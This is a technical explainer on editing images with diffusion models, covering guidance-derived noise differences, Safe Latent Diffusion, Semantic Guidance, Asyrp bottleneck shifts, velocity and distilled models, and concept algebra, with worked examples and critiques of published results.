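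The derivation doesn't show that the vector contains only the concept the prompt names. To see what else it can contain, one can convert it into a picture. An ideal noise prediction corresponds to the average of all clean images compatible with x_t, so the formula for P_t gives

(average with the prompt) − (average without it) = −√((1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t) · (ε(c) − ε(∅))

Suppose x_t is still vague, and 70 per cent of the pictures compatible with it and captioned "woman" show long hair, compared with 40 per cent of all compatible pictures. Subtracting the averages leaves some long hair, along with any differences in age, clothing and expression. The noise difference points towards everything the model associates with the prompt, so we can't tell from the label "woman" alone what the edit changes.

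This problem should ease once the noisy image determines the length of the hair, because both averages then contain the same hair and it cancels out in the subtraction.

Brack, Schramowski and colleagues (2022) give an example of such associations in *The Stable Artist*. Adding the concept "carbon emissions" to a picture of a car produced what looked like a much older car, and reducing "safety" produced a convertible. They treat these results as insights into what the model has learned, which seems fair. But someone who saw only the label "carbon emissions" would not know that the edit had changed the car's age.

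The gradient may also favour typical examples. *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025) used one-dimensional data with clusters at −1 and +1 and guided the samples with a separately trained classifier. Guidance pushed the samples away from the region where the classifier was uncertain, and different classifiers could produce entirely different paths. If implicit classifiers behave similarly, a strong edit towards "woman" would steer samples away from faces of ambiguous gender and towards those that are easiest for the model to label.

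### What strong guidance samples

At any single step, guidance with scale s follows the score of the density p_t(x | c)^s · p_t(x)^(1−s), up to normalisation. It is tempting to conclude that the finished images follow the same formula at step 0. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, disprove this with an example simple enough to solve exactly. Each "image" is one number. Without a prompt the numbers have mean 0 and variance 2, and with the prompt they have mean 0 and variance 1. The variance of the guided samples then depends on the sampler:

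| Scale s | Product formula, 2/(s+1) | Sampler that adds fresh noise, (2 − 2^(2−2s))/(2s−1) | DDIM, 2^(1−s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 7.5 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

At a guidance scale of 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, DDIM samples have about a twentieth of the variance that the product formula predicts. The formula fails because adding noise to a density and then raising it to a power gives a different result from raising it to the power first. The densities that guidance follows at successive steps are therefore not noised versions of one final density. In another example, with two separate clusters, guidance also shifted the samples away from the centre of the requested cluster.

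Bradley and Nakkiran offer a replacement explanation for samplers that add noise. In the limit of very small steps, guidance at scale s is equivalent to alternating between an ordinary DDIM step for the prompt and a random correction towards a sharpened density with exponent 2s − 1 instead of s.

Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derive the exact density for deterministic sampling. It equals the product formula multiplied by

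exp( −½ · s(s − 1) · ∫ g(t)² · ‖∇ log p_t(x | c) − ∇ log p_t(x)‖² dt )

up to normalisation, where g(t)² is the rate at which the forward process adds noise and the integral follows the path that leads to the image. By the derivation above, the squared term is the squared length of the noise difference divided by 1 − ᾱ_t. When s is greater than 1, images whose paths pass through large noise differences become rarer than the product formula predicts. A final picture therefore depends on noise differences accumulated over the whole of sampling.

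Because the noise rate varies about a hundredfold, constant guidance gives the noisiest steps far more weight in this integral. Jiang and Ma propose a schedule that evens out the weighting, and report less oversaturation and a better balance of variety and quality in three versions of Stable Diffusion. Their theorem assumes exact scores and one prompt, so it doesn't cover the masks, delays and extra prompts described below.

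Even so, strong edits probably reduce variety. In a small example in *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026), guidance at w = 5 made the samples too narrow and moved some of them into regions where real data are rare. A strong edit towards "woman" may therefore replace men with a narrower range of women than the model usually produces, and some of them may be unrealistic.

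### Suppressing a list of unwanted concepts

Safe Latent Diffusion, which Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, developed to reduce offensive images, subtracts a noise difference. Its extra prompt S is a list of words such as "hate", "violence", "nudity" and "weapons". The sampler combines three noise predictions:

ε̄ = ε(∅) + s_g · (ε(p) − ε(∅) − γ)

γ = μ · (ε(S) − ε(∅))

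Here p is the user's prompt and s_g the ordinary guidance scale. The factor μ has a separate value for every element of the noise prediction. It is zero unless ε(p) − ε(S) falls below a threshold λ, a test meant to find the elements where the user's prompt is already leading towards the unwanted content. Elsewhere it grows with the size of that difference, multiplied by a safety scale s_S, up to a limit of 1. (The printed formula takes the larger of 1 and the scaled difference, but the accompanying text describes a cap, which requires the smaller.)

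A warm-up setting delays the subtraction so that the composition can form first. A momentum setting adds a running average of earlier values of γ, which strengthens changes that keep pointing in the same direction.

Schramowski and colleagues collected 4,703 real-user prompts that were likely to give offensive results, made ten images for each prompt, and checked the images with two classifiers.

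| Setting | Warm-up steps | s_S | λ | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | – | – | – | 39% |
| Weak | 15 | 200 | 0 | 29% |
| Medium | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 19% |
| Strong | 7 | 2,000 | 0.025 | 13% |
| Maximum | 0 | 5,000 | 1.0 | 9% |

Putting the same list of words in a negative prompt left 18 per cent flagged. The 9 per cent in the last row may be mostly false alarms, since it roughly equals the classifiers' false positive rate. Only 1.5 per cent of the prompts were themselves toxic, so filtering prompts for bad words would have missed most of the problem.

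In a separate experiment on social bias, Schramowski and colleagues generated 100 images for each of 50 countries with prompts such as "japanese body". Without the edit, over 75 per cent of the images for Japan showed explicit nudity, compared with an average of 35 per cent across the countries. The strong setting reduced these figures to 12 and 9.25 per cent. But the countries' rates before and after the edit still had a rank correlation of 0.52, so the edit did not fully remove the model's association between nudity and particular nationalities.

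### Semantic Guidance, step by step

*The Stable Artist* extended this method from one unwanted concept to any number of concepts that a user wants to add or remove. It kept a fixed threshold on the difference between the original prompt's prediction and the edit prompt's. *SEGA* replaced that rule with a simpler one. The resulting method, Semantic Guidance, works as follows at each sampling step:

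1. Run the network on x_t with the empty prompt, the original prompt p and every edit prompt e_i.
2. For each edit, compute the noise difference ψ_i = ε(e_i) − ε(∅). Reverse its sign if the aim is to remove the concept.
3. Find the λ-th percentile of the absolute values in ψ_i. Keep the elements at or above it and set the others to zero. With λ = 0.95, this keeps the largest 5 per cent.
4. Multiply what remains by the edit scale s_i.
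5. Add the edits together with weights g_i to get γ.
6. Add momentum: γ becomes γ + s_m · ν, where ν starts at zero. Then update ν to β_m · ν + (1 − β_m) · γ for the next step.
7. If the warm-up is over, use ε̄ = ε(∅) + s_g · (ε(p) − ε(∅)) + γ as the noise prediction. During the warm-up, leave out γ but keep updating ν.
8. Take an ordinary sampling step with the result.

This version uses the same warm-up for all edits, though each can have its own. Each edit requires another pass through the network, so two edits need twice as many passes as ordinary guidance. The change enters both P_t and D_t, so it is open to Kwon and colleagues' objection that such shifts nearly cancel.

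An edit scale of 3 or 4 is enough for delicate changes, and *SEGA* reports that values above 20 often do no visible damage. Small edits work with λ at 0.95 or higher, while a change of style needs 0.8 to 0.9. A warm-up of 15 steps or more mostly preserves the composition, and changing the composition takes a warm-up closer to five steps.

The percentile threshold locates edits well. When the edit prompt was "glasses", the surviving elements clustered around the eyes. But regions outside this mask can still change, although *SEGA* says they will not. They receive no direct edit at that step, but the network takes the altered image as input at the next one, and its prediction can change anywhere in the image. Keeping 5 per cent of the elements also doesn't mean that only 5 per cent of the picture changes, because the selection can differ from step to step.

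The threshold selects elements by size, regardless of which concept produced them, so a sparse vector can still contain several concepts. If "woman" implies both a different jaw and long hair, the hair may change the latent more than the jaw does and be more likely to pass the threshold.

### The study on 250 faces

To measure how well its edits worked, *SEGA* used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate 250 images of "the face of a random person" and edited ten attributes. The researchers had hoped to score the results with a classifier trained on celebrity photographs. It was over 95 per cent accurate on photographs but below 20 per cent for some attributes on the generated faces, so they used human raters instead. The raters answered questions such as "Is the person wearing glasses?" with yes, no or "cannot tell". Three people judged each attribute, and an image counted only if at least two agreed.

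Adding an attribute succeeded in 95.0 per cent of the 1,922 images that lacked it. The gender and glasses edits always worked. Baldness (82.1 per cent) and bangs (82.7 per cent) had the lowest success rates, perhaps in the case of bangs because some raters didn't know the word. Removing an attribute succeeded in 92.1 per cent of 420 cases. The removal figures for individual attributes are less reliable, since only six of the original faces wore glasses. The table also gives 98.9 per cent agreement between raters for those six images, which is arithmetically impossible.

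Across four kinds of task, Semantic Guidance had an average success rate of 72.7 per cent, compared with 60.5 for Composable Diffusion and 43.3 for Prompt-to-Prompt, which edits attention maps. Composable Diffusion did better at changing style and removing objects. When Semantic Guidance and Composable Diffusion both succeeded, raters found the Semantic Guidance image closer to the original in 83 per cent of comparisons and the Composable Diffusion image closer in 13 per cent. When used to suppress offensive content, Semantic Guidance reduced the share of flagged images from 38 to 11 per cent in Stable Diffusion and from 38 to 15 per cent in DeepFloyd-IF, a model that works on pixels.

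*SEGA* also computed one noise difference for "glasses" and reused it with other prompts. This worked only with the same seed, and not always then. In one set of examples, the noise difference added glasses to three images and failed on three others. *SEGA* calls this property "uniqueness", but the result suggests that it is less general than the name implies. A noise difference is a grid of changes at particular positions, and the seed helps determine the image's layout. A noise difference that adds glasses to one face will therefore work on another only if the eyes are in much the same place.

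### Whether the edits are isolated

*SEGA* claims that concepts are largely isolated, so that several edits can act together without interfering. It tests this by applying four edits at once to images with none of the four target attributes.

| Edit | Success alone | Success with three others |
|---|---|---|
| **First combination (55 images)** | | |
| Glasses | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Smile | 99.3% | 96.4% |
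| Curls | 97.0% | 98.2% |
| Beard | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| *All four together* | | *90.7%* |
| **Second combination (45 images)** | | |
| No smile | 94.4% | 97.8% |
| Make-up | 99.0% | 97.6% |
| Hat | 99.0% | 88.6% |
| Female | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| *All four together* | | *75.6%* |

If the four edits in a combination succeeded independently, multiplying their rates would give the share of images in which all four worked. That product is about 94.7 per cent for the first combination and 84.6 per cent for the second. The observed shares were 90.7 and 75.6 per cent, which is roughly two and four fewer images, respectively.

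The joint and individual rates must rest on different counts, so the gap between them is not evidence of interference. In the first combination, the individual failure rates add up to only 5.4 per cent. If the counts were the same, at least 94.6 per cent of images would have all four attributes, even if no image failed on more than one. The observed figure is lower, and the second combination has the same problem. The counts probably differ because the individual rates leave out images on which the raters disagreed.

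Comparing each edit's success rate alone with its rate when combined with other edits is more informative. Most rates barely changed, which supports the claim that the edits can be combined. The exception is the rate for hats, which fell from 99.0 to 88.6 per cent, or about five fewer images with hats. This could be real interference between edits, although the two columns use different sets of images. The high rate for make-up is also ambiguous, because the edit towards "female" may have added some of the make-up.

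*SEGA* argues that if two of the edits had been mutually exclusive, the joint success rate would have been zero. This is true, but a nonzero rate rules out only the most extreme kind of interference.

These figures don't measure side effects, because the raters judged only whether the targets were present. The ten attributes could have allowed a partial check, such as how often the gender edit added make-up, but the tables include only the target rates. Age was not one of the attributes.

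There is indirect evidence that the edits changed more than their targets. The Fréchet Inception Distance to real photographs fell from 117.7 for the original faces to 59.9 for the edited ones. *SEGA* explains that edits such as "smiling" often removed strange-looking flaws from the face. This is a welcome side effect, but it is still a side effect. (The distance also tends to fall as the number of images rises, so part of the drop may come from a larger set of edited faces.)

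*SEGA* warns that Stable Diffusion has severe biases in the features it associates with gender, and that edits inherit them. To change gender, the paper recommends removing "male" and adding "female" together. With equal scales and no thresholds, the empty-prompt predictions cancel and the edit becomes ε("female") − ε("male"). The subtraction removes whatever the model associates equally with men and women, but keeps long hair and youth if the model associates them more with women. Concept algebra is one attempt to separate out such features. They matter in practice because Fair Diffusion uses Semantic Guidance to balance the groups a model draws.

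### Models that predict a velocity

Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and other rectified-flow models predict a velocity instead of noise. They mix image and noise along a straight line,

x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · ε

with t running from 1 at the start of sampling to 0 at the end. The velocity is the rate of change of x_t with t, which is v = ε − x_0. Solving the mixing formula for x_0 and substituting gives

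v = (ε − x_t) / (1 − t)

Two predictions made at the same x_t therefore differ by

Δv = Δε / (1 − t)

Guidance carries over directly to flow matching. *Rethinking Classifier-Free Guidance for TI2I Flow Matching* (2026) describes it as a weighted combination of scores, and velocities can be used instead because the two are equivalent. The paper adds that guidance for models with several kinds of input is relatively unexplored. A model that edits a photograph according to a prompt, for example, can leave out the prompt, the photograph or both, and each choice gives a different baseline for the noise difference.

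Most of Semantic Guidance also works unchanged after the conversion. At a given step, 1/(1 − t) multiplies every element by the same number, so the percentile threshold selects the same elements and the edit scale keeps its meaning. Momentum needs more care because it averages over steps, and the factor falls from 10 at t = 0.9 to 2 at t = 0.5. A running average of velocity differences therefore gives early steps more weight than a running average of noise differences does. Multiplying Δv by 1 − t, applying the momentum, and then converting back reproduces the original method.

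At the start of sampling, when t = 1, the input is pure noise, so an ideal noise prediction is x_t itself, whatever the prompt. But the velocity difference is still informative there, because it equals minus the difference between the predicted clean images.

These conversions are algebraically exact, but they don't guarantee good edits. *SEGA* demonstrates its method on Stable Diffusion, DeepFloyd-IF and Paella, which generates discrete image tokens, so its recommended settings would need testing on a velocity model.

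### Models with guidance built in

Every edit in this family needs noise predictions with and without a prompt, or with two different prompts. Guidance distillation makes these harder to obtain. To avoid running the network twice per step, developers train a student network to reproduce the guided result in one pass:

ε_s(p) ≈ ε(∅) + s · (ε(p) − ε(∅))

FLUX.1-dev is a model of this kind. It predicts velocities rather than noise, but the same algebra applies. Its output no longer contains separate prompted and unprompted predictions, so a user can't subtract one from the other or rescale the difference.

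Comparisons between two prompts still work if the student is accurate. The unprompted term cancels, leaving

ε_s("woman") − ε_s("man") ≈ s · (ε("woman") − ε("man"))

The result is s times too large, so the edit scale and any estimate of the gradient of log p(concept | x_t) must be divided by s.

Using the empty prompt as the baseline is riskier because it relies on the student having been trained on empty prompts. With an empty prompt, the bracket in the student's target is zero, so a perfect student with that training would return ε(∅). Without that training, the network will still produce an output, but it may not represent an unprompted prediction.

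Some students take the guidance scale as an input, which offers another way to recover the missing parts. Running the student with the same prompt at scales s_1 and s_2 gives

ε(p) − ε(∅) ≈ (ε_{s_1}(p) − ε_{s_2}(p)) / (s_1 − s_2)

Extrapolating to a scale of zero then gives the unprompted prediction. With scales of 2 and 5, for instance, the estimate is five thirds of the first output minus two thirds of the second. This calculation amplifies errors in the student's outputs, which matters because a noise difference is often small compared with the predictions. The undistilled model, where available, is the safer source of noise differences.

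## Whether a shift of the predicted noise cancels out

Semantic Guidance adds a vector to the noise prediction and uses the result in both terms of the sampling step, P_t and D_t. Kwon and colleagues proved that such an edit does almost nothing in a single small step. An edit normally lasts for many steps, so the theorem doesn't show that the whole edit has little effect. They also proposed a way to avoid the problem, called Asyrp ("asymmetric reverse process"). Their tests of it raised the more practically important question of whether a vector fitted to one image still works on another.

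### The proof

Suppose an edit changes the noise prediction at step t from ε_θ to ε_θ + Δε. Substituting this into the DDIM step changes the next noisy image by

Δx_{t−1} = κ_t · Δε

κ_t = √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}) − √ᾱ_{t−1} · √(1 − ᾱ_t) / √ᾱ_t

The positive part of κ_t comes from D_t and the negative part from P_t. Now let β_t = 1 − ᾱ_t/ᾱ_{t−1}, the fraction of the remaining signal variance that the noising process removes at step t. The factor becomes

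κ_t = ( √(1 − ᾱ_t − β_t) − √(1 − ᾱ_t) ) / √(1 − β_t)

The two square roots in the bracket differ only by β_t, so they nearly cancel when β_t is small. Kwon and colleagues conclude that Δx_{t−1} is negligible and that the shifted process produces the same images as the original.

They give 0.001 as an example of a small value for the largest β_t. But if β_t rose evenly from their smallest value, 0.00001, to 0.001 over 1,000 steps, ᾱ_t would end at about 0.60, and the noising process would never come close to pure noise. Ho and colleagues' schedule goes up to 0.02. Samplers that skip steps have even larger values. With 40 steps on that schedule, β_t is about 0.39 at the first step.

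There is a more basic problem. *Rectified Diffusion Guidance for Conditional Generation* (2024) writes the whole DDIM step with a single coefficient on the noise prediction:

x_{t−1} = (√ᾱ_{t−1} / √ᾱ_t) · x_t + κ_t · ε_θ(x_t, t)

This is the same κ_t as in the theorem, and it multiplies everything the network predicts, with or without guidance. If a small κ_t made Δε irrelevant, it would make ε_θ irrelevant too, and the sampler would return a rescaled copy of its starting noise.

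### An example with two possible images

Suppose each "image" is a single number, −1 with probability 0.8 or +1 with probability 0.2. The value +1 could stand for a group the model rarely draws. Halfway through sampling, ᾱ_t is 0.5 and the noisy image x_t is 0.

If the clean image is −1, the noise in x_t must be 1, and if it is +1, the noise must be −1. Both noise values are equally likely, so observing x_t doesn't change the original probabilities. The ideal prediction without a condition is 0.8 · 1 + 0.2 · (−1) = 0.6. The ideal prediction given the minority value, +1, is −1, so an edit towards the minority has Δε = −1 − 0.6 = −1.6.

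| Step | Change through P_t | Change through D_t | Net change in x |
|---|---|---|---|
| ᾱ from 0.5 to 0.8 | 1.431 | −0.716 | 0.716 |
| ᾱ from 0.5 to 0.51 | 1.143 | −1.120 | 0.023 |
| ᾱ from 0.5 to 0.5005 (β_t = 0.001) | 1.132 | −1.131 | 0.001 |

In the large step, D_t cancels exactly half of the change, and the other half moves x from −0.268 to 0.447. An ideal predictor would give +1 a 2 per cent chance based on the unedited number and a 93 per cent chance based on the edited one. In the two small steps, the theorem's description is accurate because almost none of the change is left.

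### Adding up the small steps

A sampler that takes small steps also takes more of them. Dividing the DDIM step by √ᾱ_{t−1} gives

x_{t−1}/√ᾱ_{t−1} = x_t/√ᾱ_t − (r_t − r_{t−1}) · ε_θ(x_t, t)

where r_t = √((1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t). If an edit adds the same Δε at every step, the differences r_t − r_{t−1} add up to the first r minus the last one, however many steps lie between. As ᾱ_t goes from 0.5 to 0.8, r_t falls from 1 to 0.5. The rescaled image moves by 0.5 · 1.6 = 0.8, and multiplying by √0.8 gives 0.716 again. Thirty small steps therefore have the same total effect as the single large one.

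This sum leaves out the network's response, which can weaken or strengthen an edit. Suppose the edit lasts for one small step, to ᾱ = 0.51, and ordinary small steps follow. At this stage x must be above about 0.32 to finish at +1. A push of 0.023 from near zero leaves x far below that, so the later predictions bring it back to −1 and the edit does not change the finished image.

If the edit continues over very small steps, the edited run reaches 0.447 at ᾱ = 0.8, while the unedited run reaches −0.368. This gap of 0.815 is larger than the simple sum predicts because the unedited run has meanwhile moved further towards −1. On the edited run, the noise difference shrinks from −1.6 to −0.27 because the unconditional prediction increasingly points to +1 as well. The edit could stop after about 16 of the 30 small steps, and ordinary sampling would still finish at +1.

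Guidance works even though it changes each small step only slightly, because successive noise differences point in roughly the same direction and later predictions build on what earlier ones changed.

Kwon and colleagues supported their theorem with an experiment in which they added random noise to the prediction in both terms, and the finished image looked identical to the original. But random noise is a poor substitute for a shift towards a concept. If the noise is fresh at each step, 100 shifts add up to only about ten times the size of one shift, while 100 shifts in a constant direction add up to a hundred times. The network is also trained to remove random disturbances, whereas it treats a consistent shift towards a smile as part of the picture.

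### Changing only the predicted clean image

Asyrp uses the altered prediction only in P_t:

x_{t−1} = √ᾱ_{t−1} · P_t(ε_θ + Δε) + D_t(ε_θ)

In the example, the large step now moves x by 1.431 and the step to 0.51 moves it by 1.143. Both changes have the same direction as before, but the first is twice as large and the second about 50 times as large. In general, putting Δε into P_t alone has the same effect on x_{t−1} as putting r_t/(r_t − r_{t−1}) · Δε into both terms. The asymmetric step therefore amplifies the shift, by a large factor when steps are small. With 1,000 steps on Ho and colleagues' schedule, the factor is about 100 at the start of sampling and about 180 at t = 513, where Asyrp's smile edit ends.

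The random-noise experiment fits this account. Adding noise to both terms had no visible effect, but adding a small amount to P_t alone quickly degraded the image.

The total of the amplified shifts also grows with the number of steps. Kwon and colleagues trained their edits with 40 steps but sampled with 1,000, so they had to multiply each shift by 40/1,000 to keep the total the same. An edit in both terms needs no such correction, because r_t − r_{t−1} shrinks as the steps get smaller.

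To find a shift, they minimised a loss with two parts. One part uses CLIP to encourage the predicted picture to change in the same direction as the text, for example from "face" to "smiling face". The other penalises differences between the edited and original predicted pictures. They first fitted Δε directly, which produced the intended attribute but lacked other properties they wanted, such as working on more than one image. They then used the same loss to fit a shift Δh_t of the bottleneck features instead.

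A small network with two convolution layers computes Δh_t from the current features. Training it for each concept takes about 20 minutes on three consumer graphics cards. Larger changes get more editing steps. The smile edit stops at t = 513, while an edit that turns a photograph into a Frida Kahlo self-portrait continues to t = 321. Each edited step requires two passes through the U-Net, one with the shift and one without.

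The effect of a shift depended on the layer. Kwon and colleagues number the bottleneck as the eighth layer. Shifts in the first six layers had hardly any visible effect. Shifts in the seventh and ninth could produce the desired changes but were difficult to tune, and shifts beyond the ninth, closer to the noise output, caused severe artefacts.

### Whether a vector works on other images

Kwon and colleagues asked 80 people to compare Asyrp with DiffusionCLIP, which fine-tunes the whole diffusion model for each edit. The figures are the share of choices that favoured Asyrp.

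| Edits | Image quality | Natural attribute change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling and sad faces | 98.4% | 88.1% | 94.9% |
| Faces as Pixar characters and Neanderthals | 71.6% | 59.8% | 63.1% |
| Churches | 73.2% | 71.8% | 76.8% |

Asyrp's lead over DiffusionCLIP is largest for smiling and sad faces, where Kwon and colleagues had to train DiffusionCLIP themselves because there were no official trained versions. The study is good evidence that Asyrp edits well, but it is not evidence about cancellation, because neither method shifts the noise prediction directly.

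Their transfer test is more relevant. They fitted a smile to one photograph, once as a bottleneck shift and once as a noise shift, then applied both shifts to other photographs. The bottleneck shift made the other people smile too. The noise shift changed the photograph it was fitted to relatively little and distorted the others, even in the best example they could find. The evidence is a few pictures with no success rate, but the contrast is clear.

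This is probably because Δε, like the noise differences in Semantic Guidance, is tied to positions in the image. A Δε fitted to make one face smile also includes that person's mouth shape and lighting. When the bottleneck is shifted instead, the U-Net's remaining layers compute a new noise prediction for each photograph. They combine the shifted features with finer detail from skip connections, which pass feature maps directly from the first half of the U-Net to the second.

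A bottleneck shift averaged over 20 images worked almost as well as one computed for each image, and so did a single shift averaged over both the images and the editing steps. Averaging sometimes changed the hair slightly. The shifts varied more from one image to another for edits that take a face outside the training data, such as the Pixar style.

### Bottleneck edits without the asymmetric step

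Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, put the bottleneck shift into both terms. The edits still worked but were weaker. Increasing the scale of the shift gave results very similar to Asyrp's, with one U-Net pass per step instead of two.

Haas and colleagues compared the pictures only by eye, but their observation agrees with the algebra. Using a larger scale in both terms reproduces the asymmetric step exactly for a shift of the noise, but only approximately for a shift of the features, because doubling Δh_t does not exactly double Δε. A single scale also can't match an amplification factor that changes during sampling, though it can still be a good compromise when the factor changes from 100 to 180.

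Their directions also transferred between faces. To find a direction, they generated images, used a classifier to select those with and without an attribute, and took the difference between the two groups' average features. A few labelled examples were enough to find a smile direction in the bottleneck, while a comparable direction in the starting noise required more than 200.

In another test, they swapped the bottleneck features of two images at every step but kept each image's starting noise. This swapped gender and other high-level properties, but not the backgrounds. The bottleneck features therefore hold much of what a caption would mention, but they don't determine the whole image.

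A direction that transfers can still change several concepts. Haas and colleagues edited 100 faces at a time and measured the average change in CLIP scores, repeating the experiment ten times. They then removed from each direction its overlap with the other four and measured again. The results for the "glasses" direction were:

| Concept scored | Original direction | After removing the overlap |
|---|---|---|
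| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Smile | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Age | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| Gender | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Hat | 0.14 | 0.36 |

As measured by CLIP, the original "glasses" direction affected age and gender about twice as much as glasses. The correction removed most of the effect on age and gender, but the edit then affected hats almost as much as glasses. The absolute sizes should be treated with caution, because CLIP may itself associate the concepts, and the gender score moved by exactly 0.66 under four of the five original directions, which suggests that it had reached a ceiling. Even so, the fact that a direction can be reused on many faces is no evidence that it affects only one concept.

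The main axes of the bottleneck features also don't reliably correspond to concepts. Haas and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a collection of features varies most, and obtained directions that changed pose, gender, age and smile. *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models* (2023) applied the same kind of analysis to 1,000 images and mainly obtained changes of colour. Differences in the model or sampler might explain the disagreement. Haas and colleagues also found the directions harder to interpret for churches and bedrooms than for aligned faces.

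### Later work on Asyrp

Later methods often keep the asymmetric step. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023), Zhang, Liu and colleagues use it to learn bottleneck directions without labels. They train a second network to predict which direction produced an edit, and how strongly it was applied, from the original and edited images. This favours directions with distinct effects. People name the directions afterwards. *FLUID* (2025) uses the asymmetric step to replace the identity of a face in a photograph.

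Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GeoNaviDiff*, repeat the explanation that changing P_t alone prevents D_t from cancelling the edit. Their criticism of Asyrp concerns the addition of Δh_t, which changes the length of the feature vector:

‖h_t + λΔh_t‖² = ‖h_t‖² + 2λ⟨h_t, Δh_t⟩ + λ²‖Δh_t‖²

Here λ is the strength of the edit. The lengths of the bottleneck and skip features are normally correlated, and earlier research found that disturbing this relation causes visible artefacts. Sun and colleagues therefore rotate h_t towards the target and keep its length constant. They train a network to compute the rotation for each image and step, with the training signal coming from edits made by StyleGAN2, a GAN whose controls are easier to separate.

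In their tests on faces, the Fréchet Inception Distance fell from 53.9 with Asyrp to 26.8 with the new method, and a measure of how far edits spread beyond their intended region fell from 0.18 to 0.08. The new method differs from Asyrp in several ways, so we can't tell from these gains how much the asymmetric step contributes. But the method suggests that a single additive vector, even in the bottleneck, only approximates the change each image requires.

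### Vectors tied to a seed

*SEGA* presents its results as a refutation of Kwon and colleagues. Its edits enter both terms and usually succeed, which refutes the claim that shifts of the predicted noise can't change the image. The results are still compatible with the calculation for one small step, once the effects of the steps are added up. It remains open which kind of edit is better. A noise edit needs only a prompt, while Asyrp needs training for each concept but gives a shift that works on many images.

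The two papers agree more about transfer between images than their claims suggest. Kwon and colleagues fitted smile shifts to the noise of one photograph, and these shifts distorted other photographs. *SEGA* limits the reuse of its noise vectors to images from the same seed. Both results indicate that a noise vector depends on the noisy image it was computed for.

A noise edit requires running the prompts again on each new face's noisy image, which gives a different vector whose side effects may also differ. A bottleneck direction can be applied unchanged to a hundred faces, so its average side effects can be measured once, as Haas and colleagues did for glasses. A similar average for noise edits describes the prompt and settings that generate the vectors, so each vector still needs its own check.

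## Isolating one concept in the predicted noise

The difference between the noise predictions for two opposite prompts, such as ε("female") − ε("male"), does not fully isolate gender. *Concept Algebra for (Score-Based) Text-Controlled Generative Models* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2023) introduced concept algebra, which limits the edit further. It estimates which directions of the noise prediction belong to one concept, takes the values along those directions from a new prompt's prediction, and keeps the rest of the original prediction. Semantic Guidance's threshold isolates a concept more roughly, because it selects elements by size alone.

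### Concepts as variables behind captions

So far, a concept has meant any property that a person could name in a caption. Wang and colleagues define this more precisely with a simple model of how captions are written. In their model, someone looks at an image, summarises its content as a set of high-level variables C, and writes the caption from C alone. A concept is any variable whose value C determines. "Is a man" and "shows a mathematician" are therefore concepts, but "pixel 14 is red" is not, because C does not include it.

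A prompt p stands for a probability distribution over concepts, Q_p. "A man" gives all the probability to one value of gender, which Wang and colleagues call sex, while "a person" divides it between two. If z is the concept to edit and w stands for all the others, the images that fit the prompt have the density

q(x | p) = Σ q(x | z, w) · Q_p(z, w)

where the sum runs over all values of z and w. The word "mathematician" does not mention gender, but in a model that draws almost only male mathematicians, Q_p gives "male" nearly all the probability. Editing can also produce distributions that no prompt describes, which is why Wang and colleagues define the theory for distributions instead of prompts.

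### Replacing one component

Before sampling, the user chooses prompts p_0, …, p_k that give the concept different values but everything else the same distribution. For gender, Wang and colleagues use "a man" and "a woman". Each sampling step then runs as follows:

1. Run the network on x_t with these prompts, the original prompt, the new prompt and the empty prompt.
2. Compute the differences ε(p_i) − ε(p_0). Together they span an estimate of the concept's subspace at x_t.
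3. Find perpendicular unit vectors u_1, u_2, … that span the same subspace, and form the projection matrix R = Σ u_i u_iᵀ. If there are many prompts, keep only the main directions of variation.
4. Replace the part of the original prediction that lies in the subspace: ε_edit = (I − R) · ε(p_orig) + R · ε(p_new).
5. Apply classifier-free guidance with ε_edit as the prompted prediction, and take an ordinary sampling step.

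The subspace depends on x_t, so the method has to estimate it again at every step.

A small example shows what the projection does. Suppose a noise prediction had only two numbers, and the network returned these:

| Prompt | Noise prediction |
|---|---|
| "a man" | (1, 0) |
| "a woman" | (4, 4) |
| Original prompt | (2, 1) |
| New prompt | (5, 0) |

The difference between "a woman" and "a man" is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the unit vector is u = (0.6, 0.8). The original prediction has a component of 0.6 · 2 + 0.8 · 1 = 2 along u, and the new one has a component of 3. Removing 2u from the original leaves (0.8, −0.6), and adding 3u gives the edited prediction, (2.6, 1.8). The edit moves the prediction one unit along u. Switching to the new prompt altogether would move it by (3, −1), more than three times as far.

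A concept with L possible values needs at most L − 1 directions, so two prompts are enough for gender if one treats it as having two values. Style has many more values, but Wang and colleagues argue that it needs a manageable number of directions because it combines simpler concepts, such as colour, brush stroke and texture, that each have few values. They estimated the style subspace from 28 named styles. At each step, a gender edit takes five passes through the network and a style edit takes about thirty, compared with two for ordinary guidance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this computational burden.

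### When two concepts can be separated

The theory rests on a condition called causal separability. It requires that one can split an image into a part x_Z that shows the concept z, a part x_W that shows the other concepts w, and a remainder ξ, and rebuild the image from them with an invertible, differentiable function. The parts must also be independent once the concepts are given:

q(x_Z, x_W, ξ | z, w) = q(x_Z | z) · q(x_W | w) · q(ξ)

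In other words, one could draw the visual features of a style without knowing the subject of the picture.

If this holds, and a prompt's distribution is also a product Q_Z · Q_W, then the density of the images is a product too. Taking the logarithm turns it into a sum, and so the score is

s = s_Z[Q_Z] + s_W[Q_W] + s_0

where s_0 is the same for every prompt. Subtracting the scores of two prompts that share Q_W removes everything except the concept z. This justifies the differences in step 2, at least for an ideal predictor. Wang and colleagues add that separability must hold for the noisy images at every step as well as for the finished picture.

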